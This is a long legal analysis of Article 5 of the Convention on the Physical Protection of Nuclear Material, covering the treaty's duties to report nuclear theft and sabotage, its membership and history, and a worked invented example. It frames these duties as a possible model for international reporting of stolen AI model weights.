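# Telling other states about stolen nuclear material: Article 5 of the CPPNM and what it offers for stolen AI model weights

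## What is the Convention, and whom does it bind?

Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), a 1979 treaty, governs what states owe one another when someone steals plutonium or uranium. A state that has joined the Convention must inform other states as soon as possible if the theft appears to concern them, and must help recover the material if another state asks. It must also name in advance an office that foreign governments can contact.

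People who worry about the theft of advanced AI models are interested in Article 5 because stolen models and stolen nuclear material create a similar problem. The government that first learns of a theft may not be the one that suffers from it. Plutonium from a laboratory in one country can turn up in another, and a stolen model can cross a border as fast as a file can be sent. A government that is warned early can watch its ports or networks. But the government that knows about the theft has reasons to keep quiet, since the theft is embarrassing and the details may help the next thief. Article 5 is a rare case of states accepting a legal duty to share such information despite these reasons.

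A thief targeting an AI company would take the model's weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up most of a modern AI model. The developer's computers adjust them little by little during training until the model performs well. Producing the weights costs far more than copying them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers, without the developer's consent and without the monitoring its customers face. The developer still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing.

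### A treaty about guarding, without inspectors

"Physical protection" means fences, guards, locks and escorts. The Convention, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets levels of protection for nuclear material during international transport. For the most sensitive category, for example, only people vetted for trustworthiness may enter the storage area, and the guards must be in close communication with a response force. The Convention also requires each state to make the theft of nuclear material a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. Other provisions, including Article 5, cover cooperation between governments.

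States adopted the Convention on 26 October 1979. It came into force on 8 February 1987, thirty days after the twenty-first state ratified it.

The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna holds the original document, and the Agency serves as the treaty's depositary, or registrar. It tells all states who has signed, ratified or left the Convention, and it convenes the conferences at which the parties review it. The IAEA's *CPPNM and its Amendment*, a page of answers to common questions, explains that the Agency also collects the laws that parties pass to implement the treaty and circulates them through a password-protected website.

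The Convention does not provide for inspections, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington) notes in its overview of the treaty. It also gives nobody the job of detecting a theft that a party doesn't report. The IAEA's inspectors work under separate agreements, known as safeguards, which aim to catch a state that diverts its own material to weapons. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) states that responsibility for guarding a state's nuclear material against theft "rests entirely with that State". The nearest thing to an inspection is an advisory visit by foreign experts, which a government has to request. Rwanda hosted one for two weeks in late 2024.

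### Why two versions run side by side

During the original negotiations, states held that guarding nuclear material at home was their own affair. The 1979 protection standards therefore apply only to international transport, including the part of a domestic journey that crosses international waters or airspace. According to NTI, fear of large-scale terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened that position. On 8 July 2005, a conference of the parties adopted an Amendment that extends the duty to protect to nuclear facilities and to peaceful nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport. The Amendment also adds smuggling and sabotage to the list of crimes and requires states to share information after sabotage.

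Even before the Amendment, the duty to report a theft covered material in domestic use, storage and transport as well as in international transport. Article 2(2) applies the Convention to peaceful nuclear material within a country, except for the protection standards in Articles 3 and 4 and a paragraph on designing protection systems for transport. Since 1987, a party has therefore owed the same notice for uranium stolen from a university laboratory as for uranium stolen from a ship. NTI's overview describes the 1979 text as covering only international transport, which is correct for the protection standards in Articles 3 and 4 but not for the duty to inform.

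Governments that refused common standards for guarding nuclear material at home still agreed to tell other states when it was stolen. The standards followed twenty-nine years later. A similar rule for AI could likewise require states to report thefts before they agree on how to prevent them.

The Amendment took nearly eleven years to come into force. Article 20 of the Convention requires two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it takes effect, which by 2016 meant 102 of them. Nicaragua and Uruguay brought the total to 102 when they deposited their papers on 8 April 2016, and the Amendment took effect thirty days later, on 8 May.

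The Amendment binds only the parties that have accepted it. The IAEA describes the Convention and the Amendment as one treaty with an amendment to it, rather than two treaties. A state cannot join the Amendment without joining the Convention, though it can do both at once. The 1979 text stays in force until all its parties have accepted the Amendment.

Iraq, for example, joined the Convention in July 2014 but has not accepted the Amendment, while its neighbours Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye have. If someone steals enriched uranium in Iraq, the 1979 text requires the government to inform the states concerned. The government has no such duty under the Convention if someone sabotages a nuclear site there without taking anything, because the rules on sabotage exist only in the Amendment. Iran, another neighbour, has joined neither version, so the Convention does not require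 it to inform other states of either theft or sabotage.

### Who is in and who is out

Most parties to the Convention are states, but regional organisations with powers in the field can also join. One has done so, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which European Union members run their common nuclear rules. When Euratom accepted the Amendment, it declared that the articles on criminal jurisdiction and extradition do not apply to it, but it made no such exception for Article 5.

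At the end of 2024, the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Convention and 137 to the Amendment, including Euratom in both totals. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* records that Mongolia became the 138th party to the Amendment on 25 April 2025. *IAEA Statement* (Okeke, 2025), a briefing to a United Nations Security Council committee in late October, gave totals of 165 and 138. Membership has nearly stopped growing. A May 2026 copy of the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, still had 138 entries, with Mongolia the newest.

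That leaves 27 parties with the 1979 text alone. Besides Iraq, they include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lebanon, Sudan, Afghanistan and Yemen, according to a comparison of two membership lists from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* and *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. None of the 27 has a working nuclear power plant, but some matter for other reasons. The Bahamas, for instance, runs one of the world's large shipping registers, and a ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies. The VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that one expert, Dr. Case-Lackner, said the absence of some flag states from the Amendment complicates the criminal law on nuclear transport.

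About thirty members of the United Nations have joined neither version. Haiti signed the Convention but never ratified it. The most important non-parties are North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and Iran, which has enriched uranium and a power reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* list Iran as a non-party to both texts. Egypt, which is building its first nuclear power station, has also joined neither, nor have Malaysia and Venezuela. Still, coverage is good among the states that hold nuclear material. All thirty parties with a working nuclear power plant have accepted the Amendment, and so has every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

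Membership totals overstate the reach of the duty because some parties refuse to deal with each other. When Azerbaijan accepted the Amendment in 2016, it declared that it would not apply the Convention or the Amendment towards Armenia. Armenia made the same declaration about Azerbaijan, and the Overheid.nl register shows no withdrawal by either side. Armenia has a nuclear power plant and a long border with Azerbaijan, so the declarations leave a gap where a neighbour would want a warning. Syria declared that joining did not imply any involvement with Israel in matters under the Convention, and both Canada and Israel deny having treaty relations with Palestine, which the totals include. Pakistan attached a more general condition that nobody may read the sharing of information under Article 5 as serving a political purpose.

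A party can also leave the Convention by giving 180 days' notice. At present, states are under pressure to join rather than to leave or rewrite it. The first review conference under the Amendment, in 2022, concluded by consensus that the text was adequate. The next will meet in Vienna from 5 to 9 April 2027.

### What counts as nuclear material

All of these duties depend on the definition of nuclear material in Article 1. It covers plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium, natural uranium in any form other than ore or ore residue, and anything that contains one of these. Uranium is "enriched" when it holds a larger share of the isotopes 235 or 233, which readily sustain a chain reaction, than uranium does in nature. The definition excludes plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off heat and suits long-lived batteries better than bombs.

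| Material | Typical place or use | Nuclear material under Article 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | Fuel for power reactors | Yes |
| Highly enriched uranium | Some research reactors | Yes |
| Plutonium from spent fuel | Reprocessing plants | Yes |
| Uranium concentrate ("yellowcake") | Uranium mills, conversion plants | Yes |
| Uranium ore and ore residue | Mines, waste heaps | No |
| Depleted uranium | Radiation shielding | No |
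| Plutonium-238 above 80 per cent | Power supplies for spacecraft | No |
| Cobalt-60, caesium-137 | Cancer treatment, industrial gauges | No |

The Convention's definition of nuclear material does not cover depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, so it counts as neither enriched nor natural. The definition sets no minimum quantity. The Convention's annexes sort material into three categories to decide how closely a state must guard it in transit, but Article 5 does not refer to them, so on its wording it applies even to a few grams of enriched uranium.

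The table broadly divides materials by how useful they are for a nuclear explosive, directly or after further processing, rather than by how dangerous they are to health. The Convention covers yellowcake, which is only mildly radioactive. It doesn't cover cobalt-60 from a hospital, which can kill a person who handles it without shielding, because no amount of cobalt-60 will sustain a chain reaction. Material like this, used for its radiation in medicine and industry, is called a radioactive source. The IAEA has a separate Code of Conduct for radioactive sources, which is not legally binding.

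Most of the thefts that reach the newspapers involve radioactive sources, and in those cases Article 5 requires nothing. In March 2026 the IAEA released figures from its Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), to which governments report voluntarily. Environment Africa Magazine (2026), in *Global atomic energy agency IAEA reveals...*, reported that the database held 4,626 incidents for the years 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. That count does not separate nuclear material from other radioactive material, though the magazine refers to "stolen nuclear materials" throughout its summary of the unresolved cases. The circumstances point towards radioactive sources. Almost 55 per cent of the thefts happened during transport, rising to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade, and industrial sources, unlike plutonium, travel to building sites and pipelines in ordinary vans.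 The number of thefts that required a state to notify others under Article 5 must therefore be smaller than 730, probably by a wide margin.

Article 2 limits the Convention to "nuclear material used for peaceful purposes", so meeting the definition of nuclear material is not enough. The Amendment keeps that limit. The Convention therefore covers fuel for a power station or a university reactor but not the plutonium core of a warhead, which is the item other governments would most want to hear about if it went missing.

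## What must a state do when nuclear material is stolen?

Article 5(2) requires a party to warn other states of a theft and to help recover the material. Subparagraph (a), as amended, requires it to "take appropriate steps to inform as soon as possible other States" that appear to it to be concerned and, "where appropriate", to inform the IAEA and other relevant organisations (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2005).

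The duty is compulsory, but almost every phrase in it leaves something for the government with the bad news to decide.

### What sets off the duty

The duty applies to theft, robbery "or other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, and to a credible threat of any of these. The Convention doesn't define these terms, but "other unlawful taking" is broad enough to cover insiders as well as burglars. If an employee walked off with uranium in their care, a reluctant government could argue that they had embezzled it rather than stolen it, since the list of crimes in Article 7 names embezzlement and fraud separately from theft and robbery. The broader phrase should cover the act either way.

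Subparagraph (a) does not apply when a plant loses material, for example by sending a drum of uranium to the wrong building or burying it with ordinary waste, because nobody has taken anything unlawfully. It also does not apply when someone uses or alters material without permission but leaves it where it was. Article 5(1) of the 1979 text mentioned unauthorised use and alteration, but that paragraph concerns the office that each state names as its contact.

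A government may have to warn other states before any theft has happened. If it learns of a credible plan to raid a fuel plant, it must inform the states concerned. Subparagraph (a) does not list failed attempts, but burglars who are still free and may try again amount to a credible threat. The Convention does not define "credible", so each government applies its own test.

The duty also falls on countries other than the one where the theft took place, because subparagraph (a) applies to "a State Party" and to "any theft". If police in one country hear from an informant about a theft in another, or find stolen uranium in the boot of a car, their government has to inform the states concerned, most obviously the state that lost the material.

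The Amendment did not add a minimum quantity to Article 5, but it did add an exemption in Article 2A(4). A state may leave material outside its system of guards and controls if it reasonably decides, given the material's type and amount and the threat, that the material doesn't need them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008) traces this exemption to a meeting of experts in June 2002. The United Kingdom proposed it, with Belgium's support, because it wanted very small quantities to stay outside nuclear regulation. The exemption applies only to Article 2A, so if someone steals ten grams of enriched uranium that a state has exempted, the state must still consider whether any other state is concerned. Usually none will be, so the size of a theft still matters in practice.

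States have twice chosen to keep the duty narrow. The 1979 text excluded military material only by implication, and the Amendment's Article 2(5) expressly excludes material "used or retained for military purposes". Some countries tried to include military material during the negotiations, according to American officials quoted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

Paraguay made the other attempt, proposing at the 2005 conference that the Convention cover all radioactive material, including the hospital and industrial sources that Article 5 leaves out. According to the IAEA's official records, the American delegate objected that regulators in the United States would not want to have to protect every radium source and dental surgery. Several other delegations said the change was too large for a one-week meeting, and Paraguay withdrew its proposal the next day.

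### Whom to tell, and how soon

The Convention's only deadline for telling other states about a theft is "as soon as possible". It sets no number of hours and does not specify when the period begins. Presumably it begins when the government learns of the theft, which may be well after the licence holder, such as a power company or a laboratory, does. Under the Amendment, the licence holder should have the prime responsibility for protecting the material, but national law determines how quickly it must report a theft to the authorities. A slow domestic reporting rule will therefore delay the warning to other states, and Article 5(2) does not clearly forbid this.

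The phrase "appropriate steps" weakens the duty further, because a party only has to make a suitable effort to inform, by whatever channel it thinks best. Article 5(2) prescribes no form or minimum content for the message. A short note saying that uranium has disappeared from a named site would probably satisfy it, even if the note left out details the recipient would want, such as the enrichment level, the type of container and the name of the suspect.

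The government that knows about the theft also decides which other states to tell. It must inform those that "appear to it" to be concerned, but no list names them. A neighbour that was not told would therefore have to argue that any government acting in good faith would have seen that the neighbour was in danger. That argument might succeed if the theft took place near the border, but it is much weaker for a country two or three borders away.

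Subparagraph (a) refers to "other States", which includes states that are not parties to the Convention. If thieves took uranium from a site in Iraq near the Iranian border, Iraq would have to inform Iran, a non-party, provided that Iran appeared to it to be concerned.

Article 5 contains no general duty to report thefts to the IAEA, though people often summarise it that way. The 1979 version of subparagraph (a), reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book*, refers only to "international organizations" and does not name the Agency. The Amendment names it but keeps the words "where appropriate", without explaining when informing the Agency would be inappropriate. A government can tell its neighbours, decide that the Agency has no useful part to play, and still comply with Article 5. Its safeguards agreement, a separate treaty with its own conditions, may require it to report a loss of material to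 the Agency.

### What the Amendment changed

The two versions of Article 5(2) are nearly identical.

| Part of Article 5(2) | 1979 text | 2005 Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence: help with recovery | For "any State that so requests" | No change |
| (a) States to inform | Those that appear to the informing party to be concerned | No change |
| (a) Organisations to inform | "where appropriate, international organizations" | Where appropriate, the IAEA "and other relevant international organizations" |
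| (b) Exchange of information | Among the parties concerned, or with international organisations, "as appropriate" | Names the IAEA and adds the words "in doing so" |
| (b)(iii) Material to return | Material "stolen or missing" | "Recovered" material "stolen or missing" |

Naming the IAEA is the only one of these edits that might change what a government does, since an official who reads the text during a crisis will at least see the Agency mentioned. The words "in doing so" tie the exchange of information more closely to the original warning. "Recovered" makes clear that the duty to return material applies only to material that has been found. The larger changes to Article 5 concern sabotage and points of contact.

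The delegates who adopted the Amendment in 2005 did not discuss the duty to inform. When their main committee reached the new Article 5, the chair noted that there were no comments and sent it to the drafters unchanged. The committee did debate the wording of other provisions at some length, including whether a clause on armed forces should say "inasmuch as" or "insofar as". Article 5 drew no comments partly because a group of experts had worked on the Amendment until March 2003, and twenty-five states had then backed a full proposal. The 2005 debates are therefore no help in interpreting "appropriate steps" or "concerned", which both date from 1979.

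### Thefts inside a country

The duty to inform has covered thefts from domestic laboratories and stores since 1987, but the usual summaries could leave readers thinking this coverage began in 2016. For example, World Nuclear News's *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) describes the original treaty as covering material during international transport.

The confusion goes back to the hardest argument of the original negotiations, which was whether the treaty should apply only to material in international transport or also to material in domestic use or storage. In June 1977 the IAEA's Director General circulated an American draft that covered nuclear facilities as well as material and transport. According to Morawiecki (1978), in *The IAEA's Role in Promoting Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Facilities*, thirty-six IAEA member states met that autumn and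 could not agree on the question. They failed again in April 1978, although they had made progress on most other points, and called a special meeting for September to deal with it.

The eventual compromise, in Article 2(2) of the 1979 text, applies most of the Convention to domestic material. The negotiators evidently considered Article 5 paragraph by paragraph, because they exempted domestic material from paragraph 3, on the design of protection systems, but not from the duty to inform. Article 2(3) protects each state's sovereign rights over its domestic material "apart from the commitments expressly undertaken", which include the duty to inform.

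Lawyers have sometimes overlooked this too. The Commonwealth's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material 1979*, a commentary from 2002, concludes that mainly the criminal provisions apply in domestic matters, and it covers Articles 5 and 6 in one sentence. Yet it also records that Pakistan had refused, in a reservation, to accept Article 2(2), and that seventeen parties had objected. Pakistan would not have needed that reservation if the 1979 text had applied only to international transport. Pakistan has since accepted the Amendment, which covers use, storage and transport in one sentence of the new Article 2(1).

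### Material that is missing but perhaps not stolen

The first sign that nuclear material has been stolen is sometimes a mismatch between its recorded weight and its measured weight. The 1979 text required nothing of a state at that stage, because a discrepancy is not yet an "unlawful taking".

The Amendment partly fills this gap. Under the new Article 2A(1)(b), a state's protection system must aim to ensure "rapid and comprehensive measures" to find "missing or stolen" material and, where appropriate, recover it. Because the clause covers "missing" material, the search should start before anyone has proved a theft. When the material is outside the state's territory, the state "shall act in accordance with article 5".

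It is debatable how far Article 2A(1)(b) extends the duty to inform. Article 5(2)(a) still mentions only theft, unlawful taking and credible threats, and the negotiators did not add "missing". But the reference to Article 5 would have little effect if a state could ignore it whenever it was unsure how its uranium had got abroad. Suppose a haulier delivers a container of uranium to the wrong country by mistake. Nobody has stolen it, but Article 2A(1)(b) refers the state to Article 5, and the sensible reading is that the state must contact the country where the container ended up.

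That reading helps only when the state knows that the material has crossed a border. While the material is missing and may still be in the country, Article 2A(1)(b) requires the state to search for it, but Article 5 does not clearly require the state to tell anyone. The duty to search does not cover material that the state has exempted under Article 2A(4).

### Does another state have to ask first?

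The opening sentence of Article 5(2) requires parties to cooperate and assist "to the maximum feasible extent", but only for a state "that so requests". The duty to inform comes next, introduced by the words "In particular". If that duty is just an example of the help described in the opening sentence, a government could claim that it owes a warning only to a state that has asked for one.

The negotiating history gives some support for this. In September 1979, the European Community's Council of Ministers instructed the European Commission, which was negotiating on behalf of Euratom, that it could accept the treaty's scope only if help after a theft depended on a request and was not automatic. The Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), written that December, reports that the Commission had tabled an amendment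 to this effect and that the amendment had formed the basis of the text that every participating state accepted. The request condition was therefore deliberate, and an important negotiator had pressed for it.

However, the European Commission describes the condition as attached to "cooperation and assistance" in the first paragraph of Article 5(2), and does not mention the duty to inform. This distinction makes sense because assistance can mean sending police officers and radiation detectors abroad for weeks. A government has good reason to want a request before doing that, but it can give a warning by telephone.

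The wording of subparagraph (a) also suggests that the duty to inform does not depend on a request. A state that has not heard of a theft cannot ask about it. Under the subparagraph, the informing government has to work out which states are concerned, which would hardly be necessary if those states had already asked. Subparagraph (b) requires parties to "render assistance, if requested", and "if requested" would be unnecessary if the request in the opening sentence governed everything below it. This last point is weaker, since treaties drafted by large committees often contain repetition.

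On balance, a party has to send the warning without waiting for a request. That conclusion rests more on the wording and common sense than on authority. The IAEA published the negotiating papers in 1982, but according to the Commonwealth commentary they are no clear guide to what the Convention means. *Physically protecting nuclear materials in transport* (Ha-Vinh, 1985), an early account by a member of the IAEA's Legal Division, concentrates on the help and does not discuss the warning. It notes that "any State" could ask for help, including one that had never joined the Convention, and calls this quite an innovation in international law.

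The opening sentence also contains the phrase "in accordance with their national law". If the need for a request does not apply to subparagraph (a), perhaps this phrase doesn't either. The answer matters little, because Article 6 separately allows a state to withhold information that its law forbids it to share.

### After the warning

Subparagraph (b) covers the steps after the warning. The parties concerned exchange information "as appropriate" to protect threatened material, check that a shipping container is intact, or recover stolen material. They must coordinate through diplomatic or other agreed channels, assist if another state asks, and ensure the return of the material.

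Article 5(2) does not specify practical details such as whether recovered uranium goes back to its owner or to the country it disappeared from, who pays for the transport, or how long the process may take. Its last sentence leaves the "means of implementation" to the parties concerned. Governments that already work well together will find this convenient, but others will have to negotiate the arrangements while the material is still missing or held as evidence.

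These follow-up duties also apply to fewer countries than may receive the warning. Subparagraph (b) binds "the States Parties concerned", so a non-party may be warned without any duty to share what its police discover or to return the material. If thieves took plutonium from a weapons programme, other states could choose to help search for it, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee points out, but the Convention would not oblige them to.

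### Arrests and verdicts

The Convention requires further notices if the authorities catch a suspect. Under Article 9, the state where the suspect is present must take suitable measures, such as detention, to ensure the person is available for trial or extradition. It must then notify, "without delay", the state where the crime took place, the suspect's state of nationality and, if the crime happened on board a ship or aircraft, the state of registration. It must also notify other states concerned where appropriate.

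This rule is firmer than the one for the theft itself. After a theft, a government has to work out which states are concerned, but after an arrest, the suspect's nationality and the place of the crime determine most of the states to notify.

Article 14(2) requires the state that prosecutes to communicate the final outcome to the states directly concerned, first if practicable, and also to the IAEA as depositary. The IAEA must then inform all states. The duty to notify the IAEA is not qualified by "where appropriate". The only notice about a theft that the Convention requires a state to send the IAEA is therefore the result of the trial, which may come years after the material vanished, or never if the police don't find a suspect.

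Under Article 14(3), a state does not have to provide information about criminal proceedings for a crime committed on its territory if both the suspect and the nuclear material remain there. This exception covers only material in domestic use, storage or transport. The Amendment extends it to crimes against nuclear facilities if the suspect has not left the country.

The exception in Article 14(3) is limited to "criminal proceedings", so it should not excuse a government from reporting the theft itself, which a neighbour needs to hear about while the uranium is still missing. A government that wanted to say little could still use the exception to withhold the suspect's name or the evidence in the case, which may be the most useful information it has a day into the investigation.

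### An example: 3.2 kilograms short

An invented case shows how these rules work together. State A has accepted the Amendment. One of its civilian laboratories, 40 kilometres from the border with State B, keeps highly enriched uranium in cans of 1.6 kilograms each. Its records list 60 kilograms. Staff count and weigh the stock every thirty days, and the total is normally within half a kilogram of the recorded amount. This time they find 56.8 kilograms, so 3.2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

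| Hours since the count | What people in State A know | Must State A inform State B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stock is 3.2 kilograms short | No |
| 6 | A second count finds two cans missing; the laboratory calls the government | Arguable |
| 20 | Camera footage from nine days earlier shows a technician carrying two cans out of a side door | Yes |
| 26 | Border records show that the technician's car entered State B that same evening | Yes, and State A should already have done so |

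At hour 0, the shortage is more than six times the usual discrepancy, which is a strong reason to start looking. It could still have an innocent cause, such as a wrong entry in the books or cans left in another room. Article 2A(1)(b) calls for a rapid search. Article 5(2)(a) does not yet apply, because there is no sign that anyone has taken anything. The government also does not know about the shortage.

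Hour 6 is difficult because nobody has shown that a person took the two cans, although whole cans do not disappear through measurement error. "Credible threat" does not quite fit a theft that may already have happened, since a threat concerns the future. It fits better if the cans may still be on the site. A staff member could have hidden them to carry out later, in which case the theft is still to come. The investigators cannot tell which has happened. A cautious government would call State B now and explain that the report is unconfirmed. A government that preferred to wait could defend the delay by citing the Convention's wording, and it would have a motive to wait, because a false alarm about weapons-usable uranium is deeply embarrassing.

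By hour 20, State A clearly has a duty to inform State B. The footage shows an unlawful taking, and State A does not need to know where the uranium is or to have arrested anyone. State B is less than an hour's drive away, so State A could hardly claim that State B did not appear to be concerned. Officials can reach State B by telephone, so "as soon as possible" ought to mean within an hour or two. The border records, available at hour 26, would make the warning more useful, but State A can send them in a second message.

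State A may need to inform states other than State B. Suppose State C, on the far side of State B, has a large seaport and has never joined the Convention. State A must inform State C too if it appears to be concerned, and the uranium could easily have travelled that far in the nine days since the theft. If the technician is a citizen of State D, State A has a reason to consider informing State D as well. Informing the IAEA seems appropriate when the missing material is highly enriched, but State A decides whether to do so.

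The footage also shows that the technician's car crossed the border nine days before anyone noticed the shortage. The drive there took only about half an hour, so no warning under Article 5 could have stopped the car at the border. A call at hour 6 instead of hour 20 gives State B only fourteen more hours to look for the uranium before someone sells it or moves it on. Counting the stock every week instead of every thirty days could have given State B several more days, but Article 5 does not regulate how often laboratories do this.

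Suppose police in State B arrest the technician at hour 70 with one of the cans. Under Article 9, State B must notify State A and State D of the arrest without delay. It must also ensure the return of the 1.6 kilograms, while the two governments exchange what they know about the second can. If State B puts the technician on trial, it reports the outcome to the states directly concerned and to the IAEA, which informs every other state.

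If police in State A had caught the technician with both cans ten kilometres before the border, Article 14(3) would have exempted State A from reporting on the trial. State A could also have reasonably decided that the theft no longer concerned any other state, in which case State B might never have heard about it.

If State A were one of the 27 parties bound only by the 1979 text, it would still have to inform State B at hour 20. But it would have had no duty under the Convention to start searching at hour 0, when the uranium was only missing.

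## What must a state do about sabotage, or a threat of it?

The duty to report thefts does not cover sabotage, because a saboteur need not take anything. The Amendment therefore added two duties in a new Article 5(3). A party that knows of a credible threat to a nuclear site in another country must act to inform that country, and a party that suffers sabotage must warn any country it thinks radiation is likely to reach. Both duties are narrower than the duty to report a theft. An exclusion for military activities also makes it doubtful whether they apply to the attacks that have most alarmed neighbouring countries since 2022.

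### How sabotage came into the Convention

The 1979 Convention covers nuclear material and does not define a nuclear facility. Sabotage mainly threatens facilities, since a reactor holds far more radioactive material than a lorry can carry. Rules against sabotage would have had to cover how states guard their own sites, which governments then considered a domestic matter. States could still have agreed to warn each other about sabotage, but they agreed to do so only for thefts.

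In 1999 several states told the IAEA that the Convention "was incomplete", according to a September 2005 report by the Agency's Director General. In November 1999 the Director General convened a meeting of experts to consider whether the Convention needed revision. In May 2001 the experts concluded that there was "a clear need to strengthen" international physical protection, partly through a well-defined amendment.

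On 9 September 2001, two days before the attacks on the United States, the Director General convened a second group to draft the amendment. The group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003 under Denis Flory of France. It adopted its report by consensus, although members still disagreed on some of the provisions in it.

Austria and twenty-four other states proposed a full text for the Amendment in July 2004. By January 2005, 55 parties, a majority, had asked for a conference. Eighty-eight states and Euratom attended it in Vienna in July 2005 and adopted the Amendment by consensus. Russia, Ukraine and the United States took part as parties. Iran and Iraq, which had not joined the Convention, sent observers.

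### What counts as sabotage

The amended Convention defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that "could directly or indirectly endanger" people or the environment through radiation. Because of the word "could", the act does not have to release anything. Someone who cuts the power to a reactor's cooling pumps, whether on site or through a computer network from another continent, commits sabotage even if the backup generators start at once.

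The Amendment defines a nuclear facility as a place, including associated buildings and equipment, that handles nuclear material and could release a significant amount of radiation or radioactive material if someone damaged it. Burning down a power station's canteen would probably not be sabotage in this sense, because the fire would expose nobody to radiation. Accidents are not sabotage either. The Convention does not apply to a facility that contains military nuclear material.

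### A threat in another country

Under Article 5(3)(a), a party that "has knowledge of a credible threat of sabotage" in another state "shall decide on appropriate steps" to inform that state as soon as possible, to help prevent the sabotage.

After a theft, a party must take appropriate steps, but here it must only decide on them. On a literal reading, a government could comply by deciding to warn the other state and then never doing so. The negotiators can't have meant that, because a warning can't prevent sabotage unless it is sent. Still, the wording gives the government more room to choose how it informs the other state and how much it reveals. This is probably because governments tend to learn of plots from informants and intercepted messages, and a detailed warning could expose the source.

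The threatened country does not have to be a party. For example, a state that has accepted the Amendment and learns of a militant plot against Iran's power reactor at Bushehr must act to inform Iran, although Iran would not have the same duty in return.

Subparagraph (a) does not cover plots against facilities in a state's own territory. Suppose police in State A uncover a plan to blow up a nuclear power station there, a few kilometres upwind of a city in State B. Article 5(3) does not require State A to tell State B. If the plan were instead to steal uranium from the station, State A would have to inform State B, provided State B appeared to State A to be concerned.

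### After the sabotage

Once sabotage has taken place, Article 5(3)(b) requires the party where it happened to take appropriate steps to inform, as soon as possible, the states "likely to be radiologically affected". The aim is to help those states limit the harm, for instance by keeping people indoors or restricting food sales.

The attacked state decides whether any other state is likely to be affected, because the test is what is likely "in its view". It knows the most about the reactor's condition, but it also has the strongest reasons to hope for the best and avoid alarming people. "Likely" is also a high threshold. If engineers put the chance of a release at one in ten, most people would want their government to warn neighbouring states, but a government that preferred to wait could say that a release was not likely.

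The duty therefore does not cover sabotage that has serious consequences but sends no radiation across a border. Suppose a technician disables part of a reactor's cooling system and the operators shut the reactor down safely. Other countries that run the same type of reactor would like to know how the technician did it, and a neighbour that buys electricity from the plant would like to know why the supply has stopped. Article 5(3)(b) gives neither a right to be told, even if the sabotage also harms workers, as long as the contamination stays on the site.

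If the technician had stolen fuel instead, the government would have had to decide which states appeared to be concerned, and a state can be concerned for many reasons besides radiation. The difference makes some sense, because stolen uranium may turn up anywhere, while radiation spreads from a known place in a direction that forecasters can estimate. A neighbour's instruments can also detect an unreported release, but they can't detect that uranium has gone missing from a store abroad.

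| | Theft, Article 5(2) | Threat of sabotage, Article 5(3)(a) | Sabotage, Article 5(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must inform | Any party | A party that knows of a threat in another state | The party where it happened |
| Whom it must inform | States that appear to it to be concerned | The threatened state | States likely, in its view, to be radiologically affected |
| Does a threat at home count? | Yes | No | No |
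| Must it inform the IAEA? | Where appropriate | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
| If another state asks for help | Help as far as feasible | Answer promptly | Answer promptly |

The opening words of Article 5(3) weaken these duties further by requiring parties to cooperate only "to the maximum feasible extent" and in accordance with their national law. In Article 5(2) the same phrases probably limit only the help with recovery, but in Article 5(3) they introduce everything that follows, including the warnings. But Article 5(3) does not say that a state must request a warning, so a government cannot argue that it was waiting for a request.

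### Requests for help

A government dealing with sabotage may need radiation specialists or equipment from abroad. Under Article 5(3)(c), a party that receives such a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help, and on what terms, and give its answer directly or through the IAEA. It may refuse, whereas after a theft parties must help to the maximum feasible extent. A quick refusal is still useful to a government that needs help urgently, because it can then ask someone else. Only a party can make a request under subparagraph (c), while any state can ask for help after a theft.

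Subparagraph (d) requires governments to coordinate through "diplomatic or other agreed channels" and leaves the details to them. Two nuclear regulators can telephone each other if they have agreed to in advance. Otherwise, the warning may have to pass through foreign ministries and embassies, which could take hours while a radioactive cloud is moving. When an attack causes a radioactive release that may cross a border, a state may instead use the channel set up by the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, since Article 5(3)(b) leaves the state's other obligations intact.

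### Attacks by armed forces

Article 2(4)(b) of the amended Convention excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, which the law of war governs. It also excludes what a state's military forces do while carrying out their official duties, "inasmuch as" other rules of international law govern it. The Amendment adds that none of this authorises anyone to use force against peaceful nuclear facilities.

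The 2005 conference left the limits of the second exclusion unclear. Mexico wanted to replace "inasmuch" with "insofar" because, as the Director General's report explains, "inasmuch as" has two meanings. It can mean "to the extent that", which would limit the exclusion to cases where some other rule governs the soldiers' conduct. It can also mean "because", which assumes that such a rule always exists. Mexico eventually accepted the clause on the understanding that it was agreeing to the Spanish version.

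Argentina proposed a definition of "military forces of a State" that covered a state's armed forces and people supporting them under their formal command, control and responsibility. Most delegations that spoke liked the idea, but some said it conflicted with their national laws on the special forces that guard nuclear material. The conference dropped the definition, so the Amendment has none to help decide whether a militia that a government arms but does not formally command counts as part of that state's military forces.

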